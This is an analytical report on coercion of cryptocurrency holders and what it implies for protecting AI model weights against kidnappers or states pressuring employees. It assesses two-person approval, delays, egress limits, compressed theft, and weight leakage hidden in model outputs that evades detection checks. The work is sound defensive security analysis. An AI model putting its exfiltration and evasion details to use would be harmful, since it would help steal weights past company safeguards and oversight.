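Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders show that strong encryption does not protect against someone who can threaten the person with the key. They show much less about keys shared among several people, because the best public sources describe no attacks on shared keys. A French kidnapping in January 2025 suggests that keeping a second key somewhere else may turn a quick robbery into a longer kidnapping for ransom, which gives the police a better chance but may be worse for the hostage.

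A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is digital money that a network of computers tracks in a public ledger. Its owner controls it with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone who has the key can sign a transfer, and nobody can reverse the transfer once the network has confirmed it. A gang can therefore steal cryptocurrency without using a van or sending anyone past a guard. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that, with no bank in the middle, an attacker can force the owner to make a transfer instead of breaking the system. Thieves can also take model weights without carrying anything away, so in this respect weights are more like cryptocurrency than banknotes.

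### How common the attacks are

A wrench attack uses physical force or threats to make someone surrender a digital key or make a transfer. The name comes from a webcomic about getting a password with a $5 wrench instead of a computer. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) was the first thorough study of these attacks. Its definition covers attacks on cryptocurrency owners but excludes insider threats that don't target an individual's own money, so most of its cases are closer to robbery or ransom kidnapping than to tiger kidnapping.

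The researchers interviewed ten people, who described 11 attacks. They also searched about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums and found nothing, but over 45 million posts on the forum Bitcointalk included three victims' accounts of attacks. Most of their data came from 146 news articles, in which they found 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023. Of these, 70 succeeded, 29 failed, and six had unclear outcomes. Only 31 of the 105 were mainly kidnappings or confinements. Another 38 were burglaries, and 23 were robberies, 17 of them during face-to-face trades.

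All but two of the articles came from a public list kept by Jameson Lopp, the chief security officer of Casa, a company that helps customers divide their keys. In his conference talk *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp (2025) said that 66% of about 225 attacks had succeeded. This is close to the academic figure, but both rest largely on the same list, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Lopp also acknowledged that his alerts are in English, so he may miss attacks reported in other languages.

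Many victims never go to the police, though nobody knows how many. Ordekian and colleagues' interviewees had reported two of their 11 attacks, which is consistent with a true reporting rate between about 2% and 52%. Lopp's estimate that only a quarter of attacks become known is therefore little more than a guess. He also cited the study's 672 forum posts about physical attacks as evidence that many go unrecorded, but only three of those posts were victims' accounts.

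Lopp recorded about 70 attacks in 2025, the most in any year of his list, according to The Block's *A record year for wrench attacks* (2026). The security firm CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* put confirmed losses at $40.9 million, while the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put them at $58 million. Chainalysis counted another $30 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

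Chainalysis also found that attackers are succeeding less often. Victims paid in 67% of attempts in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France. Attacks on people who have no cryptocurrency fail regardless of wallet security, so the fall doesn't show that wallets have improved. The share of the money sought that attackers obtained fell much less, from about 32% in 2025 to 28% in early 2026, though these percentages are rough because ransom demands are often inflated.

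### The French cases

In the early hours of 21 January 2025, a gang abducted David Balland and his wife from their home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing private keys. Hogg (2025) reports in *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger* that the kidnappers took the couple to separate places and demanded a ransom from another co-founder. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, they wanted €10 million and cut off one of Balland's fingers to speed up the payment.

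Investigators allowed the other co-founder, Eric Larchevêque, to pay part of the ransom, which kept the negotiations going and helped them find the kidnappers. An elite police unit freed Balland the day after the abduction and freed his wife, who was tied up in a vehicle, a day later, according to NPR's *Kidnappers in France target cryptocurrency entrepreneurs for ransom* (2025). Police arrested ten people.

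The authorities also traced, froze and seized almost all of the ransom. Thieves may be unable to spend the money even though nobody can reverse the transfer. The public ledger shows where the money goes, an exchange (a company that holds and trades cryptocurrency for customers) can freeze what thieves deposit, and some cryptocurrencies have an issuer that can freeze them directly.

Other gangs seized relatives. Fortune (2025) reported in May 2025 that kidnappers demanding millions of euros had cut off a finger of a cryptocurrency millionaire's father and sent the son a video. Police freed the father after two days. In another case, captors held a magistrate and her 67-year-old mother for about 30 hours because the magistrate's partner had a senior job at a cryptocurrency start-up, according to Asianet Newsable. Chainalysis found that by early 2026, attackers in over 40% of French cases were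 targeting relatives or acquaintances instead of the holder.

Many attacks are much shorter. On 8 January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code. In late November, police took seven people into custody over the attack, according to *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026).

Chainalysis thinks leaked data is the most likely cause of the French wave. In 2024, a tax official allegedly stole files listing the names, addresses and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency holders and sold them to criminals. Attacks became more frequent after January 2026, when the authorities made the case public and a tax-reporting company, Waltio, disclosed a separate leak affecting about 50,000 users. The timing suggests that the second leak or imitation may also have contributed.

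French counts differ widely because they cover different things. Chainalysis knew of 19 violent incidents in 2025 and 30 in the first half of 2026. A police memo described by CoinGeek counted around 40 kidnappings and hostage-takings from July 2023 to the end of 2025. RTL's podcast series *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts* counts 147 kidnappings and attempted kidnappings since 2023.

By mid-2026 the French authorities had made about 200 arrests and charged 88 people, more than ten of them minors. In July the government announced a plan that relies on intelligence, a network of experts and better coordination between police forces (Bayard, 2026, *Crypto-kidnappings*). In September gendarmes arrested four people on suspicion of ordering kidnappings. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that three of them had allegedly run the network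 through social media from their prison cells. If so, longer sentences alone are unlikely to stop such organisers.

### Wallets that need several signatures

A multi-signature wallet requires a quorum of keys to sign each transfer. The owner of a 2-of-3 wallet, for example, might keep one key at home, a second in a bank deposit box and a third with a company. She can sign a transfer with the key at home, but the network does not accept it until one of the other keys has also been used to sign it. Each key produces its own signature, whereas Shamir's scheme combines shares to rebuild a single key, so one computer briefly holds the whole secret.

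Ordekian and colleagues recommend these wallets partly because they let a victim plausibly say that she can't move the money. They add that the wallets are harder to set up and may make it easier for owners to lock themselves out. Lopp also recommends the wallets. But neither source describes an attack in which such a wallet stopped a theft, or led captors to hold someone longer or seize a second person. Such cases may well exist but go unreported, since victims have good reason not to describe their security in public.

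A captor's options depend mainly on where the other keys are. If both keys are in the house, he can take both, so requiring a second signature gives no protection. If one is in a deposit box, he can make the owner fetch it when the bank opens. If her brother has it, the captor can seize him or make her phone and beg him to sign. If a company has it, the captor can make her request a signature and sound normal, so the company needs the same checks as the remote operator of a vault.

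The owner can show her captor that the wallet needs two signatures, but she can't prove that she has no way to get the second one, since she could have hidden a spare key. Lopp described a victim in 2025 whose captors tortured him for two or three weeks. He gave them nothing and eventually escaped. Lopp didn't say how the man stored his keys, but some captors evidently persist for weeks without getting any money.

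The Ledger kidnapping best shows what happens when captors demand money from someone they haven't seized. Larchevêque was free to work with the police, whereas a captive with sole control of the money could have transferred it, perhaps within the hour, leaving the gang no need to negotiate. But the gang cut off Balland's finger to make Larchevêque hurry, and a hostage could face the same danger if a second keyholder is out of reach. This is only an analogy, because nobody has said that Balland and Larchevêque shared a key.

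### Transfers that wait

Ordekian and colleagues report some direct evidence that delays can help, but from only two cases. In both, attackers forced the victim to start a transfer through an exchange that held transfers for 24 hours, and the exchange stopped the transfer after the victim flagged it. The victims must have been able to contact the exchange within a day, so neither case tests a delay against a gang that keeps its hostage until the money arrives.

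People who hold their own keys can set up a similar wait with some wallets. The wallet announces a transfer, which cannot become final until a set time has passed. During that time, someone with a separate key can cancel the transfer or send the money to a safer address.

A captor who knows about the delay can wait it out. A 24-hour delay may not deter him, since three of the French gangs held their hostages for about that long or longer. Police freed Balland and the father, which suggests that long captivity is risky for kidnappers, but rescues are also more likely to make the news than ransoms paid quietly.

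If a gang again has a 0.8 chance of going unnoticed for 24 hours, it has about a 0.99 chance of going unnoticed for 40 minutes, and a week's delay would lower that to 0.21. A cash centre can't make its branches wait a week for money, but someone with long-term savings can often wait that long. But a gang that didn't believe the delay was real, or decided to sit it out, might hold a family for days.

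The owner should probably give the cancelling key to someone else, who also gets an alert when a transfer starts, because captors can take the key from her or stop her from using it. If a friend in another town has it, the captors have to find and control him too, or persuade him to let the delay end without cancelling the transfer. The friend then faces the same choice as someone who can veto the opening of a bank vault, probably with no training and with someone he loves in danger.

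### Limits and decoys

Ordekian and colleagues think criminals target cryptocurrency partly because a single transfer has no upper limit, whereas it is hard to force someone to make a very large bank payment. A wallet can impose a limit, for example by requiring a second signature for anything above £2,000 a day.

A captor can then take £2,000 for each day he holds the owner, or force her to raise the limit. Raising it should therefore take at least as long, and need as many signatures, as making a large transfer. In the earlier model, seizing one household is profitable only if the gang takes more than £125,000, which would take about two months at £2,000 a day. So a limit could make the attack pointless for a gang that knows about it, provided most of the owner's money is out of her reach.

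A duress code can open a decoy wallet in place of the real one. The decoy might satisfy a robber who met his victim at a face-to-face trade, but it is much less likely to satisfy a gang that has bought a tax file listing the victim's holdings. Even without a file, a captor who knows that decoys exist can keep demanding another code, as he can with duress codes in general.

Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could go further and produce a false proof that the owner has no funds. This might save someone whose captor trusts the proof. But once captors learn that the software can produce false proofs, they have no reason to trust a genuine one, so someone who really has no cryptocurrency can't prove it. This is a serious drawback because gangs seize people they only assume to be rich. Ordekian and colleagues note that working in the industry can be enough to make someone a target,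 however little they own.

### Why an owner is not an institution

A bank can deter robbers with a notice saying that its staff can't open the safe, but a cryptocurrency owner can't easily advertise her multi-signature wallet without revealing to burglars that she has cryptocurrency. Eight of the ten people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed advised keeping a low profile. Her defences therefore mostly take effect once an attack has begun, when they can limit the loss but it is too late to deter the attackers.

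Lopp argues that owners could deter gangs collectively, because criminals learn from each successful attack that owners are easy targets. If most owners used wallets they couldn't empty alone, gangs would probably come to expect less from an attack. But an owner who sets up such a wallet today takes on all the inconvenience, while much of the benefit goes to other people. An employer can avoid this problem by imposing one rule on all its staff.

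Most owners also don't have guards or anyone like a remote operator. They tend to choose relatives, friends or business partners as their other keyholders, and a gang that has studied the owner may know where those people live.

A captor also has some reason to think that an owner can get around a wallet she designed herself, while an employee can truthfully say that she didn't write the rule and can't change it.

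The success rates of wrench attacks are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack on a well-defended institution would succeed. The closest cases in Ordekian and colleagues' data are three raids in which offenders broke into cryptocurrency businesses and assaulted employees, but the study does not report their outcomes separately.

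## How exposed to coercion are the people who can reach AI model weights?

Some employees of AI companies can copy model weights or approve a colleague's request to copy them, which exposes them to coercion much as bank keyholders are exposed. Hacking a company or recruiting one of its staff is probably still easier than kidnapping someone. But as companies get better at preventing hacking and recruitment, attackers will have more reason to coerce employees who have legitimate access.

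### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the numbers a company adjusts in training until the model produces useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He still needs computers to run the model, but RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which he may be able to work out from the weights.

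A thief who steals model weights copies them, so the company still has its own and may not notice the theft. The company can't recall or disable the stolen copy, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that a thief could run a stolen model without the company's monitoring and safeguards. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports of leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral.

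The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, far more than anyone could memorise. Captors would therefore need a researcher's access to the company's systems, just as the gangs that Control Risks studied needed an employee in the building. But RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember. Captors could get it by questioning her, and a two-person rule for opening files would not stop them.

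RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* suggests that protecting this kind of knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work. Those restrictions would reduce opportunities to pressure staff but also make the jobs much less pleasant.

### Who can reach the weights

Most people who use a model send it prompts and read its answers, which gives them no access to the weights. Researchers who fine-tune a model or study its internal workings often need more direct access, as do engineers who set up copies in new data centres. Other staff can change the code that controls access, or approve access requests without handling the files.

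RAND suggested limits on each kind of access for a company that wants to withstand criminal groups and insiders. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical.

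Reducing the number of people with access gives attackers fewer targets, but it doesn't help much against coercion if any two people with access are enough. The earlier example assumed a 0.2 chance that a gang could easily reach any given keyholder. The chance that it could easily reach at least two is then 0.93 with 20 keyholders and almost 1 with 100. RAND's rule for copying the full weights is stricter, because the approvers must include a key executive such as the head of information security. If only one executive can give that approval, the chance falls to about 0.20, but that executive becomes much more exposed than anyone else.

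Coercion of cloud providers' staff may also be a risk. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage by those three companies. The argument is disputed, partly because people disagree about whether "access" means permission to open the weights or the ability to reach machines that process them. The second meaning matters more for coercion, because captors care about what their victim can do, whether or not the employer allows it.

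### How RAND expects pressure to work

RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights, and extortion is one of five that work mainly through people. An attacker can threaten an employee, or the employee's friends and family, with physical, legal or financial harm. RAND's examples range from a threat of prosecution to the kidnapping and torture of relatives.

Attackers can also create their own leverage. In one of RAND's scenarios, someone persuades an employee to copy an apparently unimportant file, then tells him it was a serious breach and threatens to report him unless he keeps helping. An employer can weaken this threat by making it safe to confess early. RAND recommends that staff be able to report a lost device easily and without blame, and the same approach would suit reporting a first improper favour.

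RAND thought that criminals as well as states could coerce people with access to model weights. Even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, though a state may also be able to jail people. Attackers can lie about who they are, so an employee may not know whether a threat comes from a local gang or a foreign intelligence service.

These judgements rest on fairly little specialist evidence. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats, and their views on attacks through people varied much more than their views on ordinary hacking. RAND also mostly assumed that a foreign state would want to steal the weights secretly, which is hard to do by kidnapping someone.

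### What RAND's security levels require

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. The first two are not designed to stop insiders. For the other three, the table shows the measures that matter most for coercion. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approval or presence of several people | Other relevant measures |
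|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Several people, including a key executive, approve each full copy | Security staff review sensitive actions, and employees learn to recognise and report suspicious approaches |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval | Changes to the code that controls access wait, for example for 24 hours, so that others can block them |
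| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone | Senior officials and staff with sensitive access get physical protection and counterintelligence support |

The level 4 rule on physical access is stricter than ordinary dual control because two coerced employees would still need someone else's approval, which the keyholders in Belfast did not need.

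RAND recommends personal protection for staff only at level 5, which seems late because RAND thinks a minor criminal could easily threaten an employee. The level 3 measures limit what a coerced employee can hand over but do little to prevent threats against her. The level 5 recommendation mentions officials and employees but not their relatives, whom a tiger kidnapper would be likely to seize.

In one of RAND's examples for level 3, each approved researcher may take up to one gigabyte of output a month from a system holding the weights. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of a model's stored size, since a compressed or partial copy may still be useful. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes. One coerced researcher would need more than eight years to take that much, while fifty could do it in two months. The quota therefore works well against a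 gang holding one researcher's family, but less well against a state that can pressure many employees for a long time.

### Work on the highest level

In a 2024 report, RAND thought no company could yet reach security level 5. The report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to get there, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, and it published a first draft standard in March 2026.

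The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. At the £100,000 per household assumed in the earlier model, that budget would pay for thousands of kidnappings, so the cost would not stop such an attacker, though the fear of exposure might.

The standard requires two people to authorise operations on the weights of protected models. At least one must be a custodian, a staff member with the highest of five clearance levels. Only people with that clearance can enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation mainly as protection against the compromise of one person. They consider this especially important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly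 as governments can.

The draft also reproduces general US government guidance that organisations should consider rotating these duties to reduce collusion. Rotation could also make coercion harder, but only if the rota stays private. In Belfast, dozens of people could see which two keyholders would be on duty.

Staff with higher clearance have to report foreign contacts and travel, which may reveal an approach early. The company also rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months. Screening can find debts or secrets that would make someone easy to blackmail, and according to RAND, the US government considers "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress" in its clearance process. But, as with bank staff, vetting offers little protection against tiger kidnapping.

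### What Anthropic says it protects against

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. Anthropic has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, hoping to detect and block a theft before it finishes.

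Anthropic listed coercing employees to assist in an attack among the threats it had considered. But it excluded "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state from the protection that ASL-3 is meant to provide. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic defines the group as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An honest engineer with no criminal skill counts if she can request access, and she is the person a kidnapper would most want to coerce.

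If a criminal gang coerces an employee who cannot reach the weights, perhaps to get his laptop, the stated protection covers both the gang and the employee. If the same gang coerces an engineer who can reach the weights, the protection covers the gang but not the engineer. The definitions do not make clear whether the gang's inclusion or the engineer's exclusion takes precedence.

In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a second employee still had to approve access to model weights, but sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company remained out of scope. Anthropic said that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had made so far. It is therefore not claiming that the two-party rule would withstand coercion.

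Anthropic has set a higher standard for the industry than it claimed to meet itself. Version 3 of its safety policy recommends that AI companies protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A rule that stops a dishonest chief executive from taking the weights should also stop one whose family is being held hostage, provided the other approvers don't give in.

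The exclusions may have changed since February. Anthropic revised the appendix on weight security in its August 2026 risk report, partly because AI models are getting better at hacking, according to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What has happened and what is conjecture

RAND looked for successful cases of each kind of attack. Its two examples of extortion both involve states, and neither concerns model weights. In one, Russia was accused of threatening to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make them spy. In the other, the human rights organisation Freedom House reported that China had intimidated and coerced exiles around the world on a larger scale than any other country.

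RAND also cites cases closer to the work of an AI company. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held guns on employees who resisted. In Chicago, robbers incapacitated a guard at a data centre and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. US border officers detained an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and pressured him into letting them search his work phone.

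These cases show that attackers have used force against data-centre staff and that states have coerced people through relatives. It is reasonable to infer that a state could combine the two to obtain model weights, but these cases don't demonstrate it. The Chicago robbers wanted equipment worth thousands of dollars, and the soldiers in Myanmar were taking control of the country.

Pressure through relatives abroad could work differently from a tiger kidnapping. A state could threaten to arrest an engineer's parents without sending anyone to the country where she works. The police there would have no hostages to rescue. The threat could also last for months, so a time delay of a day or two would make little difference. The engineer would have more time to ask for help, but her employer might be unable to protect her parents.

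Employers might respond by refusing to hire people with family in certain countries. That would be unfair to many honest applicants, and it would not protect the remaining staff, whose families a gang could seize at home. A confidential way to report threats, with a promise that no one will lose their job for asking for help, seems more useful, because an employee who expects to lose her career if she reports a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet.

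### Would anyone bother with kidnapping?

Most attackers probably have easier options than coercing staff. A state that has already built hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost, and RAND notes that even a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a computer. Hackers can also work from another country, whereas kidnappers have to control people in person and risk arrest.

Some attackers may not need the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without permission. Nobody took any weights or threatened anyone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors' access route stayed open for several weeks, and the model was reachable for about two of them.

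Attackers can also try to recruit insiders. Spies have worked for money or out of political conviction, and an attacker can invent a story to suit the person approached. For example, RAND suggests that an attacker could persuade an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping would slow it down. The thieves in the Sandia study rarely managed to recruit insiders, but intelligence services may find it easier because they can spend years on an approach.

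The main counterargument is that coercion becomes more attractive as companies close the other routes to the weights. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. If a company isolates its network and allows only approved code to run near the weights, hackers have far fewer ways to reach them, but some employees must still be able to move the model.

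A rough calculation suggests that the disagreement depends on the consequences a state expects from kidnapping. Suppose that hacking costs the state £2 million per successful theft. In the earlier model, seizing two households costs about £312,500 per success, so kidnapping is much cheaper if the state counts only direct costs. But suppose it also expects each kidnapping attempt to cost it an average of £10 million through arrests, sanctions and retaliation. With the model's 0.64 chance of success, kidnapping then costs about £16 million per success, and hacking remains cheaper until defences make it eight times as expensive.

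If the expected cost of exposure is only £1 million, kidnapping is slightly cheaper from the start. These figures are all invented, but they suggest that the comparison depends more on how much an attacker fears getting caught than on the price of vans and guards. A state that can hire local criminals and deny any connection may fear exposure much less than one whose own officers must do the work.

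AI could make kidnapping either more or less attractive to attackers. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable, which would make hacking easier and kidnapping less worthwhile. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, which would have the opposite effect. Anthropic does not claim to stop a state that targets it, so a capable state probably has little need to kidnap anyone at present. Companies that reach level 4 or 5 should expect that to change, and should protect their staff before it does.

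## Which multi-person rules for model weights would withstand coercion?

Requiring a colleague to approve each export of model weights would probably not stop a gang that is holding an engineer's family. Limiting data transfers so that a full copy takes weeks to leave looks much stronger, as does designing the system so that no employee can make a readable copy. At least one company already limits how fast data can leave, but the hardware needed to prevent employees from making any readable copies does not fully exist yet.

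Suppose a gang takes over an engineer's home on a Sunday night and tells her to export her company's best model by Monday evening. She can request an export, but a second employee must approve it. The gang must get that approval and then keep control until the copying finishes. Who approves the export largely determines whom else the gang must control, and the connection speed determines how long the copying takes.

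### One request under five designs

If a colleague on the engineer's team can approve the export, the gang may not need to control anyone else. The engineer gives a plausible reason, such as a move to new servers, and her colleague approves it on his screen. If he asks questions, she can tell him that her family is being held hostage, and he may approve out of sympathy. He might notice that nobody had planned a move or that the destination looks odd, but people who approve several requests a day are unlikely to check each one.

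Some controls described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) work better against stolen passwords than against coercion. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and systems holding weights accept only approved devices. A hacker with a stolen password soon loses access, but a coerced engineer can keep logging in on her approved laptop. Anthropic's block on staff writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter is more useful against coercion, because a gang that wanted the model on its own server would also need someone who could change that rule.

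If a computer randomly picks the approver from a pool of 20 after an engineer requests an export of the weights, the gang can't know in advance whose family to seize. If it targets one of the 20 anyway, it has a 5% chance of choosing the right person. It therefore has to rely on the engineer to deceive or persuade whoever the computer picks. An approver from another team probably feels less loyalty to her, but he may also know too little about her work to recognise a false reason, so he needs a list of planned exports to check the request against.

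An approver at another site who has to call back the employee requesting an export can also check with the intended recipient, as a bank's remote operator checks with the branch. A genuine export has a recipient expecting it, such as the team setting up a new data centre, so the gang would have to coerce or fool the approver in one city and the recipient in another.

With a delay, notice and veto, an approved export might wait 48 hours while the system alerts three people at other sites, any of whom can cancel it. The gang then has to get past all three. If each has an independent 50% chance of recognising the export as suspicious and cancelling it, all three will let it through one time in eight. The gang also has to hide the family for two more days. At the earlier figure of a 0.8 chance of going unnoticed each day, its overall chance is about 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.08, even if the approver agrees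 at once. (These probabilities are invented, like those in the earlier model.)

Under the last design, no employee can export readable weights. The company stores them encrypted, and the AI chips decrypt them internally with keys that even the surrounding computer can't read. Thiergart and colleagues propose this in their draft standard for security level 5. If the engineer sends a copy to another data centre, only the chips there can decrypt it, so the file is useless to the gang and she can truthfully say that she can't do what it wants.

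The gang would next target the people who decide what the chips run, such as staff who sign approved programs or the manufacturer's staff who sign the chip's basic software. The draft forbids interactive coding on the systems that hold the weights and requires every program there to be tested and signed. A coerced signer would therefore have to get a malicious program past other people's checks.

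Current chips fall short of this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the necessary isolation, and that commercial chip security does not cover physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data. New security features take years to design into chips, so companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

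An AI model could also serve as an approver. It has no family for a gang to seize, but an engineer could still deceive it, and the gang could target whoever can change its instructions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company was using its Claude models to help review routine code changes, a much less sensitive job.

### How long the copying takes

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed using the size of model weights to make them harder to steal. Weights are very large files, unlike most data that people want to protect, so a company can protect them with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time.

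Suppose the model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit is 50 gigabytes a day, so copying it takes 40 days. The Northern Bank gang controlled its keyholders for about a day, long enough to copy 2.5% of the model. A gang with a 0.8 chance of going unnoticed each day has about a one in 7,500 chance of lasting 40 days. The engineer would also have to go to work as usual for nearly six weeks while her family was missing from school and work.

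The 2-terabyte figure is illustrative but realistic. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote of "multi-terabyte model weights". A commenter on the 2026 post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated Grok-4's size at 1.5 to 3 terabytes, based on Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters. The 50-gigabyte figure is more speculative, because Anthropic describes its egress limits without giving a number, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the threshold for each company to set.

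An egress limit is attractive against coercion because it doesn't depend on an engineer resisting threats or on her colleagues refusing to help her. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

But the 40-day estimate is too long if the thief can compress the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this danger, and RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the model's stored size. That is 200 gigabytes, which would take four days to steal. A gang has a 0.41 chance of going unnoticed for that long, so the limit would have to fall to 5 gigabytes a day to restore the 40 days.

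A limit of 50 gigabytes a day would also be far too low for a large system that has to send answers to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 terabyte of text a day. Correcting an arithmetic error raises that estimate to about 4 terabytes, but using a commenter's lower figure for the share of traffic that is output brings it back to about 1. With a limit of 1 terabyte a day, attackers could send out a 2-terabyte model in two days, and a copy a tenth of that size in under five hours.

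Another commenter pointed out that a thief who used the whole allowance would block every customer's answers, and somebody would surely notice. But with a tenth of the allowance, the thief could still take the compressed copy in two days.

Companies can compress text too. The post reports that language models can shrink chatbot conversations to about a tenth to a fifth of their original size, so a company could cut its limit by the same factor and still serve everyone. Sending out the full model would then take 10 to 20 days, and sending out the compressed copy would take one or two. In a more extreme method, a weaker model outside the secure system asks a stronger one inside up to ten yes-or-no questions. This uses very little data, but on harder tests it closed only 7% to 38% of the performance gap between the two models, and it is not ready for use.

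The limit also has to cover the whole site. If each of 10,000 servers had its own allowance of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled them all could take 2 terabytes in about six minutes. If the engineer can raise the limit with one command, the gang will make her do that first, so raising it should require the same approvals and delay as an export. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit.

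If the company notices the copying on the third day, it has lost at most 150 gigabytes. Cutting the connection would save the rest, but it would also alert the gang while it still held the family. The company could instead keep the transfer running with useless data while the police search, though the gang might notice if it checked the files as they arrived.

### Ways round the limit

A storage device bypasses the egress limit. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and an engineer who can connect one to the right machine needs hours instead of weeks. Thiergart and colleagues require staff to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the limit, so banning drives is not enough. The company must also ensure that whoever carries a drive can't unlock it, so that a gang holding the carrier would also need someone at the receiving site.

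The draft bars anyone from being alone in the most sensitive areas, so the engineer would have to hide the drive from a colleague or win him over, and then get it through the interlocking doors at the exit. Discarded equipment is another risk, so RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends tracking and destroying old hardware. Attackers could also take the machines by force, and the list of attacks that Nevo reproduces from RAND includes armed break-in.

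Long-lasting threats are harder to defend against. A blackmailer, or a state that has threatened the engineer's parents abroad, can tell her to take so little data each day that the traffic looks normal. At 1 gigabyte a day, removing the compressed copy would take 200 days.

She might also alter the software that serves customers so that it hides pieces of the weights in its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers for signs of this and blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a later version of such checks on four models. The checks quickly caught cruder attacks, but after 250 responses they still hadn't caught some careful ones that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token (a word or part of a word).

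That is a tiny leak, but large companies produce a lot of text. At 0.03 bits per token and 2 bytes of text per token, a company sending out 1 terabyte a day would leak almost 2 gigabytes a day. The attacker would have the whole compressed copy in about three and a half months. This estimate is pessimistic, because the attacker would have to control every server and the checks might catch him after more than 250 responses.

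No practical limit on outgoing data can protect small secrets. At 50 gigabytes a day, a 100-megabyte file of private adjustments to a model leaves the network in about three minutes, and an encryption key leaves almost instantly. Captors may also learn some secrets by questioning the engineer, in which case no data has to cross the network.

### Why a late alarm is worth less than at a bank

Copying weights leaves nothing missing, so the company may discover the theft only if somebody examines the records of outgoing data, whereas a robbed bank finds out when somebody next looks in the vault. The company also can't withdraw stolen weights as Northern Bank withdrew its notes, because weights have no serial numbers to cancel. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies forensic watermarks, hidden marks that can help show where a copy came from. They might help identify a thief,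 but they don't stop anyone from running the model.

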